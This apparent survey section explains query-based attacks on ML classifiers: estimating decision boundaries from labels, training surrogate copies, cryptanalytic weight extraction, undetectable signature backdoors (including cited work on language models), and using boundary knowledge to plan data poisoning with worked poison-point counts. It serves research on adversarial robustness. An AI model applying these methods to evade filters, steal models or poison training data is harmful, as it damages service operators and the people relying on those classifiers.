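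Some classifiers reveal extra information through a third label, such as SpamBayes's "unsure". *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) analyses classifiers that refuse to answer for some inputs. If the classifier refuses only near the boundary, the attacker learns from every refusal that the boundary is close. The attacker can then find it with a number of queries proportional to $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the type of classifier and $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs that the attacker's copy of the classifier may get wrong. Refusing at random reveals nothing about the boundary.

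The extra information does not always help. In one dimension, labels alone allow a binary search. Gaikwad finds that, for many common distributions of inputs, linear classifiers are about as easy to learn from labels alone as with the extra information. In the worst cases, though, labels alone require about $1/\varepsilon$ times as many queries.

### Curved boundaries

A neural network's boundary curves or bends, so line searches cannot recover it as a single set of weights. Over a short enough distance, however, most of the boundary is almost flat. The attacker can use binary search to find a point on the boundary, then estimate its direction there from the labels the classifier gives nearby inputs. Researchers usually describe this direction by the normal, the line perpendicular to the boundary.

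One way to find the normal closely resembles the Lowd and Meek algorithm. In *Normal Alignment* (2026), the attacker starts on the boundary, changes one feature slightly, and then uses binary search along another feature to return to the boundary. The ratio of the two changes gives the relative influence of the two features at that point. Repeating this for every feature gives the normal, but a typical photograph in image classification research has about 150,000 pixel values. At ten queries per value, finding the normal at one point takes about 1.5 million queries.

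A cheaper method is to nudge the boundary point in random directions and average the results. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate the normal as

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_i)\,u_i$$

Here $x$ is the boundary point, each $u_i$ is a random direction, $\delta$ is the small nudge size and $B$ is the number of nudges. The function $\phi$ is +1 if the nudged input gets the label the attacker wants and −1 otherwise. The formula therefore adds the directions that produce that label and subtracts the others. Movements along the boundary tend to cancel out, leaving the direction across it.

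In the two-feature example, the true normal at (1.5, 1) is 26.6 degrees from the $a$ axis. Four small nudges of equal size (up, down, left and right) give an estimate of 45 degrees. Adding the four diagonals gives 22.5 degrees. A larger number of random nudges would bring the estimate closer to the true angle.

Binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so most of the nudged inputs may get the same label. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average label from each label. Their full attack takes a step in the estimated direction, uses binary search to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original input, and estimates the direction again. It uses 100 nudges in the first round and more in later rounds.

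The earlier Boundary Attack takes random steps and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original while still being misclassified. On a network that classified small colour photographs, the median distance from the original image to the misclassified version after 1,000 queries was 0.56 for the new attack and 2.78 for Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 0.13 and 0.27. Boundary Attack made little use of the steps it rejected, while the new attack used every prediction to estimate the direction.

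*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still estimates the normal from the labels of random nudges, but makes the nudges in a compressed representation of the image. Other recent methods do not estimate the normal. *GuidedRay* (2026) looks for a direction along which the distance from the original input to the boundary is small.

An attacker can compare how far the boundary is in two directions by moving the same distance in each and querying the two points. If only one point has changed class, the boundary is closer in that direction, so two queries can replace two binary searches. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, build on this idea. They use patterns in the original image to choose a promising first direction without any queries, then decide which blocks of pixels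 to brighten or darken.

With a limit of 50 queries per image, one attack beat the success rate of the previous best method by 32.5% on a standard image classifier. Fifty queries are far too few to measure the effect of 150,000 pixel values, but the attack can work because an evader only needs to find one place where the boundary is close enough to the original image.

### Training a surrogate on the answers

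Instead of measuring the boundary directly, an attacker can train a surrogate on the victim's answers and use the surrogate's boundary as an estimate. As Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, put it, querying creates a training set for the attacker. The usual procedure is:

1. Query the victim on some initial inputs and record the labels.
2. Train a surrogate on these labelled inputs.
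3. Find new inputs close to the surrogate's boundary, where it is least certain of the label.
4. Query the victim on the new inputs, add the answers to the training set and retrain the surrogate.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the query budget runs out.

Queries near the surrogate's boundary are more likely to expose its mistakes than queries far from it, where the victim usually returns the label the surrogate already predicts. Step 3 uses only the surrogate, so the attacker can search millions of candidate inputs without sending any to the victim.

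Tramèr and colleagues tested this on the same linear models as the Lowd and Meek algorithm. With 827 queries on average, the surrogate agreed with the victim on more than 99% of test inputs. The Lowd and Meek algorithm needed more than twice as many queries, but it was more efficient once the query budget was large enough to search along every feature.

Gaikwad repeated the comparison on a model that predicts income from 68 features. One attack trained the surrogate on the labels of random inputs. Another used ActiveThief, which chooses inputs the surrogate is uncertain about. In the third, every random query also returned a counterfactual, the nearest input on the other side of the boundary. Some services provide counterfactuals as explanations, for example by telling a rejected applicant what income would have been enough. The table shows how often the surrogate agreed with the victim.

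| Queries | Random inputs, labels only | ActiveThief, labels only | Random inputs, labels and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.8% | 63.1% | 87.6% |
| 50 | 80.8% | 81.5% | 90.5% |
| 200 | 90.5% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| 1,000 | 97.6% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99.5% | 99.98% | 99.994% |

Choosing the queries carefully made almost no difference at first but helped a lot after 200 queries. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, had described the likely reason. A surrogate trained on very little data is so inaccurate that inputs near its boundary may be far from the victim's. They recommend training it on ordinary labelled data first. They also keep some ordinary data in each later round, because a surrogate trained only on inputs near the boundary starts to misclassify easy inputs.

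The victim in this experiment was a logistic regression, so 69 queries would have recovered it exactly if it had returned precise confidence scores. Counterfactuals also reduced the number of queries needed on the other six tasks Gaikwad tested. Reaching 98% agreement took about 5 to 200 times as many random queries with labels alone as with both labels and counterfactuals.

Other explanations can help too. *Cutpurse* (2026) compares two attacks that receive the same explanations of which features influenced each prediction but choose their queries differently. The new method improved agreement between the copy and the original model in 18 of 25 combinations of model and dataset. It helped little with decision trees, which the older attack already copied almost perfectly.

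Neural networks were harder to copy. Tramèr and colleagues needed 108,200 queries on average to copy networks of only about 1,000 parameters with 99.2% agreement on test data. Choosing queries near the boundary worked little better than choosing them at random.

More queries do not always produce a better copy. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) tests attacks on graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. For one attack that started without real data, the copies' agreement with the victim was 47% after 687 queries and 44% after 13,752. With the larger budget, six of ten copies predicted the same class for every item. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), two of four attacks on language models produced copies that resembled the victim much less after 10,000 queries than after 100.

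### Knowing part of the boundary or all of it

For a linear classifier, one point on the boundary and its orientation at that point determine the rest of the boundary. In other classifiers, the boundary may change direction just outside the region the attacker has queried, or have a separate part elsewhere.

Suppose the rule in the two-feature example also classified every input with $a$ above 10 as negative. The attacker's queries would all have returned the same labels, so the attacker would have recovered the same line and missed the second boundary at $a = 10$. A surrogate could also miss it if the attacker's data contained no values of $a$ above 10.

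Many neural networks have a decision boundary made of flat pieces. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) explains that in networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero until their input passes a threshold, the boundary bends where a unit switches on or off. Each bend therefore reveals something about the network's weights, and an attacker who follows the boundary from bend to bend can, in principle, reconstruct the whole network from labels alone. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) gives a method for doing this, but *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that the number of queries can still grow exponentially with the network's depth.

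Following the boundary is also difficult in practice. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) points out that estimates of the normal always contain some error, which the attacker may mistake for a bend. Large steps along the boundary can skip real bends, while small steps require a huge number of queries. It is still unclear how much work the method takes on trained deep networks.

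Most attackers accept a surrogate that gives the same predictions as the victim on most inputs. Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) argue in *'Security Theater'* that even a straight-line approximation of a curved boundary can be good enough for evasion, because the attacker can make up for the errors by sending more attacks. Sending more attacks does not help an attacker who cares about one particular input.

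How often a surrogate agrees with the victim also depends on which inputs the attacker tests. Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement on ordinary test data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the feature space. Their copies of classifiers with more than two classes matched the originals more often on ordinary data, probably because most of it was far from any boundary. A 2026 survey of privacy attacks, also titled *SoK*, warns that a copy can agree with a decision tree on nearly all ordinary data and still miss whole branches of the tree. The survey recommends reporting how agreement changes with the number of queries.

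If a surrogate agrees with a spam filter on 99% of 10,000 emails, it disagrees on the other 100, and these are likely to be close to the filter's boundary. The email the attacker cares about could be one of them. The attacker can check that email's current label with one query, and with a few dozen more can find where the boundary crosses some lines leading away from it.

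## What can unlimited queries reveal, and what stays hidden?

With unlimited queries, the attacker could extend the search from one email to the whole boundary. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, place black-box and white-box attackers at the two ends of a scale measured in queries. As the number of queries grows without bound, the attacker learns the classifying function exactly, meaning the label the classifier gives to every possible input. For many classifiers, a real attacker runs out of time long before that. A poisoner also needs to know how the classifier will change when the defender retrains it, which the function alone does not determine.

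### Unlimited and feasible numbers of queries

The most direct way to map a classifier is to query a grid of points. With 10 features and ten values for each, the grid has $10^{10}$ points, and an attacker who sends 1,000 queries a second would finish in about 116 days. With 100 features, the grid has $10^{100}$ points and would take $10^{97}$ seconds, while the universe is only about $4\times10^{17}$ seconds old. Even a complete grid doesn't show what the classifier predicts for inputs between its points.

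If the attacker knows that the boundary is flat, about 1,500 queries are enough for the same 100 features, because each answer also narrows down the labels of many other inputs. The number of queries needed to map a classifier depends mostly on how much the attacker can infer from each answer.

Lowd and Meek give a counterexample in which the attacker can infer almost nothing. The classifier labels every input positive except two, and the attacker knows only one of them. Each query that misses the other rules out a single input. If each input records whether each of 100 words is present, there are about $10^{30}$ inputs to search.

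Linear classifiers with Boolean (present-or-absent) features can also be hard to recover. Lowd and Meek prove that the earlier problem of finding out whether a feature ever affects the label is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve it quickly in every case. Suppose three words add 6, 10 and 14 to a message's score, a fourth adds 1, and the filter blocks scores above 16. The fourth word matters only when the other three add exactly 16, which requires the first two words without the third. If the filter blocked scores above 18 instead, the fourth word would never matter. An attacker can try every combination of four words, but 100 words have too many combinations to try.

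This is a worst case, and most of Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers did find a word that flipped the label. But if a word never affects any label, no number of queries can reveal its weight. The word could start to affect labels if retraining changes the other weights.

### A lower bound on queries

Głuch and Urbanke ask how many queries an evader needs to do at least half as much damage as someone who knows the classifier exactly. Damage means the share of inputs an attacker can get misclassified by changing each one slightly. Their evader has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm, the data distribution and the correct label of every input, but not which training examples the defender drew or any random choices the algorithm made.

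They prove that the number of queries $q$ must satisfy

$$q \ge \log_2\left(\frac{1-\kappa}{\max_p \Pr[p\text{ succeeds}]}\right)$$

Here $p$ is a plan for how to change every input, and $\kappa$ is the attacker's permitted chance of failure. The probability is taken over all the classifiers that training might have produced. The proof is a counting argument. There are $2^q$ possible combinations of $q$ yes-or-no answers, so the attacker can use them to choose among at most $2^q$ different plans. If no plan works against more than one in a million of the possible classifiers, an attacker who accepts a 1% chance of failure needs at least 20 queries.

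Głuch and Urbanke bound the number of queries an attacker needs in terms of the entropy of decision boundaries. The more the boundary could vary from one training set to another, the more queries the attacker needs.

One example is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The training data lie on two parallel line segments, one for each class. Each stretch of the boundary between the segments depends only on the training examples near it, so queries in one stretch reveal little about the others. To do close to the maximum damage, the attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples. If the defender trains a linear classifier on the same data, two binary searches approximately locate its boundary, however many examples there are.

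Głuch and Urbanke's other main example is a neural network whose units square their inputs. It learns to separate points on two concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and its boundary is an ellipsoid. About $d^2$ numbers describe an ellipsoid, so they expect about $d^2$ queries to be enough for an attack. Their lower bound on the number of queries is proportional to $d$. They proved it for a simplified model of the network's errors and only conjecture that it holds for the network itself. In 500 dimensions, the lower bound is on the order of 500 queries, while the attack they expect to be possible would use on the order of 250,000.

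Another of their bounds grows slowly with the classifier's accuracy. In an earlier experiment with 500 dimensions, a network of this type had an estimated error rate of $10^{-20}$, although small changes to the inputs could make it misclassify about half of them. Even under favourable assumptions, the bound for such a network is only about 64 queries. These results can rule out attacks with very few queries, but they offer little protection against an attacker who can send thousands.

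### Finding a useful point without mapping the boundary

An attacker may not need to know most of the boundary. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies classifiers that divide the inputs into two sets, at least one of which is convex. In a convex set, the straight line between any two points stays inside the set. This family includes linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere.

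The attacker wants to change a malicious input as little as possible while getting the classifier to accept it. The search below applies when the malicious set is convex and the size of a change is the sum of the changes to each feature.

1. Choose a cost $c$ between the largest cost known to be too small and the smallest cost known to work.
2. Change one feature of the malicious input by $c$ and query the result. Do this for every feature, both upwards and downwards.
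3. If the classifier accepts any of these points, $c$ is enough, so try a smaller cost.
4. If it rejects them all, then it also rejects every input that costs $c$ or less, because all such inputs lie between the queried points. Try a larger cost.

With 100 features, each round takes at most 200 queries. If the initial upper and lower bounds on the size of the smallest possible change differ by a factor of 1,000, the attacker can get within 10% of that minimum in seven rounds, or at most 1,400 queries, plus any needed to find the initial bounds. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features, whereas recovering the whole boundary of a convex set can take exponentially many.

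Nelson and colleagues assume that the classifier stays fixed during the attack, so they treat its training data and learning method as irrelevant. That assumption is reasonable for evasion but not for poisoning, which works by changing the classifier.

### Why learnable classifiers are easy to copy

*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves that if a defender can learn a type of classifier efficiently, an attacker can efficiently copy the result. The attacker draws inputs from the same distribution as the defender's data, queries the classifier for their labels, and trains a surrogate of the same type on them. At least one classifier of that type, the defender's own, gets all of these labels right, even if none could get every true label right when the defender was learning.

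This is consistent with the hard cases above because the copy only has to agree with the original on nearly all ordinary inputs. It can miss an isolated point that hardly ever occurs, as in Lowd and Meek's counterexample. The theorem doesn't cover convex sets in general, since no algorithm can learn all of them efficiently. It also doesn't cover deep neural networks, whose training often works well but without this kind of guarantee.

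Vorobeychik and Li tested the idea on the Enron emails, a public collection of company mail, with two standard types of spam filter. The more effective learning algorithm produced a better filter, but an attacker who used the same algorithm also got a better copy of the filter.

A defender can make copying harder by answering at random. Suppose the defender has two classifiers that disagree on a share $\Delta$ of inputs, and uses the first with probability $p$ and the second otherwise. The attacker's best single copy then has an error of

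$$\Delta\min(p,\,1-p)$$

If the classifiers disagree on 10% of inputs and the defender uses each half the time, the copy disagrees with the service's answers 5% of the time. In Vorobeychik and Li's experiments, this advantage shrank as the defender got more training data, because the two classifiers became more alike.

The formula assumes that the attacker fits one fixed classifier to the answers. An attacker with unlimited queries could instead send each input repeatedly and count how often each label comes back, which would reveal where the two classifiers disagree. The defender could prevent this by always using the same classifier for a given input, but the service would then have one fixed boundary again, though a more complicated one.

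### Recovering a neural network's parameters

Cryptography researchers have tried to recover the parameters of neural networks as well as reproduce their predictions. In the 1990s, the mathematician Charles Fefferman proved that the complete outputs of one type of network determine its architecture and weights, apart from changes that leave the outputs the same, such as reordering its units. The proof gave no practical way to find the architecture and weights, and it assumed access to exact numerical outputs.

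The decision boundary of a ReLU network bends where a unit switches on or off. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* used these bends to recover 935,370 parameters of an image classifier. In those tests, though, the researchers read some of the information from inside the model instead of working it out from labels.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, from September 2026, carried out the whole attack on trained networks using labels alone. The networks were small, with four or six layers of 16 units, and classified images of handwritten digits or clothing. The attack collects the points where the boundary bends, groups those that belong to the same unit, and works through the network layer by layer. It must also determine on which side of the bend each unit is active. An earlier method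 determined this by walking along the boundary, which would have taken many more queries. The new method compares the boundary's direction on the two sides of bends the attacker has already found.

The attack recovered every unit that was active on more than 1% of random inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 inputs made of random noise rather than real images. The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for the four-layer networks, or about two months at 1,000 queries a second, and about 106 billion for the six-layer ones, or more than three years. The four-layer networks have about 13,500 parameters, so the attack used nearly 400,000 queries per parameter. Tramèr and colleagues needed only about 100 queries per parameter to train surrogates of their even smaller networks, so an attacker who only wants similar predictions has little reason to recover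 the exact weights.

Units that are always on are particularly hard to recover. They never cause a bend, so the attacker cannot find their weights directly, even though those weights affect every later layer. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* found units in 20-layer networks whose chance of switching fell exponentially with depth. It proposed working out an always-on unit's effect from bends caused by the next layer. The resulting copy matches the original as long as the unit stays on, but retraining could change that.

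These attacks also make the strong assumptions that the attacker can query any list of numbers, including ones that are not valid images, and that the service calculates its answers very precisely. Most also assume that the attacker knows the architecture, but this may not be necessary. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, recovered the architecture of every convolutional network they tested, including from hard labels. Units in these networks take input from small patches of an image, so the pattern of zeros in the recovered weights shows the size and spacing of the patches. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* made grouping the bends several orders of magnitude faster, but the attacker still has to collect them.

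An attacker who knows the label of every input still cannot determine the classifier's scores, because doubling every score leaves the labels unchanged. The scores matter for poisoning because the training loss usually depends on them. For example, if two logistic regression models have the same boundary but one has weights twice as large, the same poison point can change them differently when training continues from those weights.

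### Backdoors that queries cannot find

Some classifiers have parts of their boundary that no efficient attacker can find with queries. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can use digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce, to add a backdoor to any classifier.

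The backdoored classifier treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last few digits of some numbers, as a possible signature. The applicant gets the original classifier's decision unless the signature is valid, which it almost never is. A valid signature gets the applicant the decision the company wants, so the company can sell applicants small changes that guarantee a loan.

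Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. Seeing other applicants' signed applications doesn't help. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An attacker with unlimited queries would eventually find the backdoor by trying every possible signature. With any realistic number of queries, the attacker could build a copy of the classifier that passes every test but lacks the backdoor.

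Planting this backdoor requires control of the training process, so an attacker who can only add training examples cannot do it. Goldwasser and colleagues also expect that someone with full access to the model could usually detect backdoors planted through poisoned data.

In this work, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell backdoored models from those that honest training produces. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses the same definition. In the black-box version, the algorithm can only send queries. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the white-box version is stronger because the algorithm also gets every parameter and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve white-box undetectability for a particular type of classifier by tampering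 only with the random numbers used in training.

### The same function can come from different training

Głuch and Urbanke point out that an attacker who knows the training set and the learning algorithm can compute the classifier without any queries, if the algorithm makes no random choices. The attacker usually can't work backward from the classifier to the training set and algorithm, because many combinations of the two produce the same classifier.

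Even unlimited queries before the poisoning may not show the attacker which learning algorithm the defender uses. For example, a classifier with one feature might be trained on the examples 1 and 3 in the lower class and 7 and 9 in the upper class. One algorithm puts the boundary halfway between the class averages, and another puts it halfway between the two closest examples of opposite classes, 3 and 7. Both put it at 5, so the two classifiers give every input the same label. But if the attacker adds the value 30 to the upper class, the first algorithm moves the boundary to about 8.7, while the second leaves it at 5. Unlimited queries may not reveal the number of training examples either, as the earlier comparison of 10 and 1,000 examples showed.

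Goldwasser and colleagues prove a more extreme version of this for neural networks. Any network can be converted into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same output for every input but does not change when trained further by gradient descent, the standard method. If the defender updates a model by continuing to train it on new data, poison could change the original network but leave the converted one unchanged. Nobody would build such a network by accident, and training from scratch would remove the difference. But the construction proves that an attacker can know a network's output for every input and still be unable to predict how training on new data will change it.

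How much an attacker can learn about the training data from the decision boundary depends on the learning algorithm. A nearest-neighbour classifier's boundary runs halfway between training examples of opposite classes, so an attacker who maps it precisely can work out a lot about the examples on either side. Examples surrounded by others of their own class do not affect the boundary, so mapping it does not reveal them. They can still matter to a poisoner, because a poison point placed among them changes the predicted labels of fewer inputs than one placed in an empty region.

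### What a poisoner still needs to know

The table lists the main facts about training that the function can leave open, and what a poisoner might use in their place.

| Unknown | Why a poisoner might need it | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | To calculate the effect of each poison point | Similar data from another source |
| Size of the training set | To decide how many poison points to add | An estimate from public information, or extra poison |
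| Learning algorithm and its settings | To train a surrogate that responds to poison as the victim will | The architecture, if queries reveal it, and common settings |
| Data filters | To choose poison that the defender will not remove | Poison that resembles ordinary data |
| Date of the next retraining | To insert the poison in time and use the target afterwards | Repeated queries, which can show that a model has changed but not when it will change next |

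An attack that only has to do general damage, like the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, doesn't need most of these.

Membership inference is a privacy attack that uses queries to test whether a particular example was in the training set, often by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. If the service returns only labels, the attacker can estimate how far the example is from the boundary instead. Membership inference could help a poisoner check whether their substitute data overlap with the real training set. But the attacker must already have the example and usually can't be certain of the answer. If two training sets produce exactly the same function, the attacker cannot tell from queries which one the defender used.

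An attacker can use property inference to estimate facts about the training set as a whole, such as the share of emails written in Spanish. A common method is to train many surrogates, some on data with the property and some on data without it, and see which group the victim resembles. The attacker therefore first needs suitable data and a good guess at the learning algorithm. Knowing the share of Spanish emails could help the attacker build a more realistic surrogate, but it would not tell them the total number of emails.

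Neither method directly reveals the defender's filters or retraining schedule. An attacker who has added examples to the training data could use membership inference to check whether those examples got past the filters, but only after the defender has retrained the model.

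## How does knowing the boundary help an attacker choose what to poison?

A poisoner has to choose which input to target and where to put the poison points. Queries can help the poisoner choose a target, because they show how far each candidate is from the decision boundary. The best place for the poison depends on how the learning algorithm responds to new data, and the current classifier's predictions reveal much less about that.

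A spammer with fifty variants of a pitch can query the filter with all of them. If one gets through, the spammer doesn't need to poison anything. If all of them are blocked, the spammer can target the variant closest to the boundary. A spammer who must deliver one particular version can't choose a target this way.

### A threshold between two averages

Suppose a classifier has one feature and puts its threshold midway between the averages of two classes. Class A has 100 training examples with an average of 0, and class B has an average of 10, so the threshold is 5. The attacker wants the classifier to put a target slightly above 5 in class A, and adds $k$ examples labelled A, all with the value 10. Class A's average rises to $10k/(100+k)$, and the threshold moves to

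$$5+\frac{5k}{100+k}$$

The table shows how many poison points it takes to move the threshold past two possible targets, and how the number changes if class A starts with 10,000 examples.

| Target | Poison points, 100 examples in A | Poison points, 10,000 examples in A | Share of class A that must be poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 12 | 1,112 | just over 10% |
| 7 | 67 | 6,667 | just over 40% |

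An attacker can locate the threshold with a few queries and so know in advance that 5.5 is the easier target. But the original classifier makes the same predictions with 100 training examples as with 10,000, so the attacker cannot learn from queries whether to prepare 12 poison points or 1,112.

The attacker needs to know the learning algorithm and the class averages even to work out the share of poison needed. Averages of 4 and 6 would also put the threshold at 5, but then about 17% of class A would have to be poison for the threshold to reach the target at 5.5.

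The number of poison points needed also depends on where the attacker puts them. With 100 examples in class A, moving the threshold past 5.5 takes 23 poison points at 5.5, 12 at 10, or 4 at 30. For this algorithm, each poison point moves the threshold more the further it is from the rest of class A.

Suppose the defender instead puts the threshold midway between the two closest examples of opposite classes. If the highest example in class A is 3 and the lowest in class B is 7, the threshold is again 5. A single poison point labelled A at 4.5 moves it to 5.75, however many other examples there are. The first algorithm would need 29 poison points at 4.5 to reach the same target. The best place for poison is therefore close to the boundary under this algorithm and far from it under the first, although the two classifiers gave identical predictions before the attack.

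### Boundary distance and the cost of an attack

In this example, the target closer to the boundary always needs less poison. *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that estimates each training example's distance from the boundary and the number of poison points needed to attack it. The tool estimates the distance by moving the example in small steps in many random directions until the predicted class changes, then taking the shortest distance. This uses only predictions, so an attacker with enough queries could do the same. The tool finds the number of poison points by simulating an attack on each example and retraining the model after every added point.

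The tool includes two attacks. StingRay, from Suciu and colleagues' experiments, modifies real examples of the class the attacker wants. The other, which Ma and colleagues call the binary-search attack, starts at the midpoint between the target and its nearest neighbour in the desired class. If the midpoint falls in the desired class, it becomes a poison point. Otherwise, the attack tries a point closer to the neighbour. Each retraining moves the boundary towards the target, and the attack repeats until the target's label flips.

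The binary-search attack is unusual because it uses predictions to help choose where to place the poison. But in practice the attacker would need a surrogate model, because the attack retrains the model after each poison point.

Ma and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker and tested logistic regression on 400 images of handwritten digits and 400 emails. The hardest digit to flip with StingRay needed 14 poison points, or 3.5% of the size of the training set. One target email needed 51 poison points and another needed 29. The attack on the first also increased the number of missed spam messages from 16 to 30. Most of the other emails whose labels flipped had been close to the original boundary, so boundary distance may also help an attacker predict side effects.

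The study does not report how well boundary distance predicts the number of poison points. If distance were a reliable predictor, an attacker could compare targets without simulating an attack on each one, which took about 15 minutes for 400 examples.

### Why equally distant targets can differ

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) found that boundary distance alone can be misleading. They attacked linear classifiers trained on 1,430 synthetic datasets and on US census records, targeting subgroups of the data instead of single inputs. They measured difficulty as the number of poison points needed to make the classifier mislabel at least half of a subgroup, divided by the number of clean training examples.

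Subgroups were generally easier to attack when the two classes overlapped, which puts many examples close to the boundary. In one dataset with overlapping classes, the hardest illustrated attack needed poison equal to 3.5% of the clean data, while the illustrated attacks on a well-separated dataset needed between 5% and 36%. But in the well-separated dataset, attacking one subgroup took only half as many poison points as attacking another of about the same size and distance from the boundary.

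The difference comes partly from the other training examples. A straight boundary can't misclassify a subgroup surrounded by correctly classified data without also misclassifying some of that data, and those examples pull the boundary back during training. A subgroup at the edge of the data may be easier to separate from the rest.

Rose and colleagues measured this resistance by finding a model that misclassified the subgroup and comparing its loss on the clean training data with the original model's loss. A small difference means a model can get the subgroup wrong while fitting the rest of the data well. This difference correlated strongly with difficulty on both the synthetic and the census data, but the subgroup's size and the original model's accuracy and loss on it did not. Accuracy and loss are related to the subgroup's average distance from the boundary, but Rose and colleagues did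 not test distance itself as a predictor.

The census data include two groups of women in clerical jobs that differ only in their recorded relationship status. The groups were similar in size, and the original model classified both perfectly. Attacking the group recorded as "not in family" took roughly 1,100 poison points, equal to 7% of the 15,682 training examples. Attacking the group recorded as "unmarried" took roughly 310, or 2%.

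To estimate the loss difference, an attacker needs the training data or a similar dataset, and a model that makes the desired mistake. Queries can reveal the original model's predictions but not its training data.

### A lower bound on poison points

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) prove a bound that includes the same loss difference in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*. Their attacker first chooses a "target model", a classifier that makes the desired mistake, and then picks poison points that move the victim's model towards it. At each step, the attacker adds a point that the current model fits much worse than the target model does. If the training loss is convex and training includes a suitable penalty on large weights, the victim's model approaches the target model as the attacker adds points.

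Without the terms for that penalty, the number of poison points needed to reproduce the target model exactly is at least

$$\max_{\theta}\;\frac{L(\theta_p;D_c)-L(\theta;D_c)}{\max_{x,y}\,[\,\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\theta_p;x,y)\,]}$$

Here $\theta_p$ is the target model, $\theta$ is any rival model and $D_c$ is the clean training set. The numerator is how much higher the target model's total loss on the clean data is than the rival's. The denominator is the largest amount by which the rival's loss on a single poison point $(x,y)$ can exceed the target model's. If the target model's total loss is 500 higher and each poison point can offset at most 2 of that, the attacker needs at least 250 poison points. With ten times as much clean data of the same kind, the attacker needs at least 2,500.

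*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a similar relationship for individual inputs. The conjecture is that if even the most efficient learning algorithm needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input accurately, no defence trained on $N$ examples can tolerate more than $N/n$ poison points, up to a constant factor. For an input with $n = 50$, that is on the order of 200 poison points in a training set of 10,000, and 20,000 in a training set of a million. The boundary's position doesn't reveal $N$ or $n$.

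Suya and colleagues tested their attack on three subgroups in the census data. It used between 1,866 and 2,163 poison points, while the lower bounds ranged from 1,667 to 1,863. The attack was therefore close to optimal for the models it produced. In one test on handwritten digits, it used 1,737 points and the lower bound was 874, so a better attack might exist.

The bound applies to a particular target model, and another model might make the same mistake with fewer poison points. In one example from Rose and colleagues, switching to a target model with a better fit to the clean data reduced the number of poison points from 647 to 87. Suya and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training data and the whole training process, which makes such a model easier to find.

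### Stability during training

These results are for linear classifiers. For neural networks, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* examines which images are easiest to poison. The main experiments use small colour photographs in ten classes, and the attacker subtly alters 1% of the training images without changing their labels.

The attack's average success rate was 79% across 900 combinations of 100 plane pictures and nine wrong classes. But it worked every time in 59% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time in 17%.

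The researchers trained 100 clean models from different random starting points and recorded each model's predictions after every pass through the training data. Images that the models classified correctly throughout training were harder to poison. Among images of planes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 most stable and 94% of the time on the 50 least stable. Some of the least stable images may have needed no attack, because clean models sometimes already predicted the class the attacker wanted.

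Confidence scores from the finished models did not show the same pattern. The attacker wanted the victim to classify airplanes as birds. The table compares stable airplanes with less stable ones that the models still classified with high confidence.

| Images | Correct predictions during training | Final confidence in the correct class | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most stable | 99.6% | 99.85% | 47% |
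| Less stable | 92.5% | 99.99% | 91% |

An attacker who chose the image with the lowest confidence score would have tended to pick from the harder group. Confidence is not the same as distance to the boundary, so measuring that distance directly might have worked better.

Boundary distance is likely to be an imperfect guide because it measures how far an input has to move to cross a fixed boundary, while a poisoner changes the model instead of the input. The researchers therefore measured how large a change to the model's parameters would give an image the desired wrong label. In eight of the ten image classes, this change was smaller on average for the easiest wrong class than for the hardest. Calculating it requires the parameters themselves, which the attacker cannot get from a few queries.

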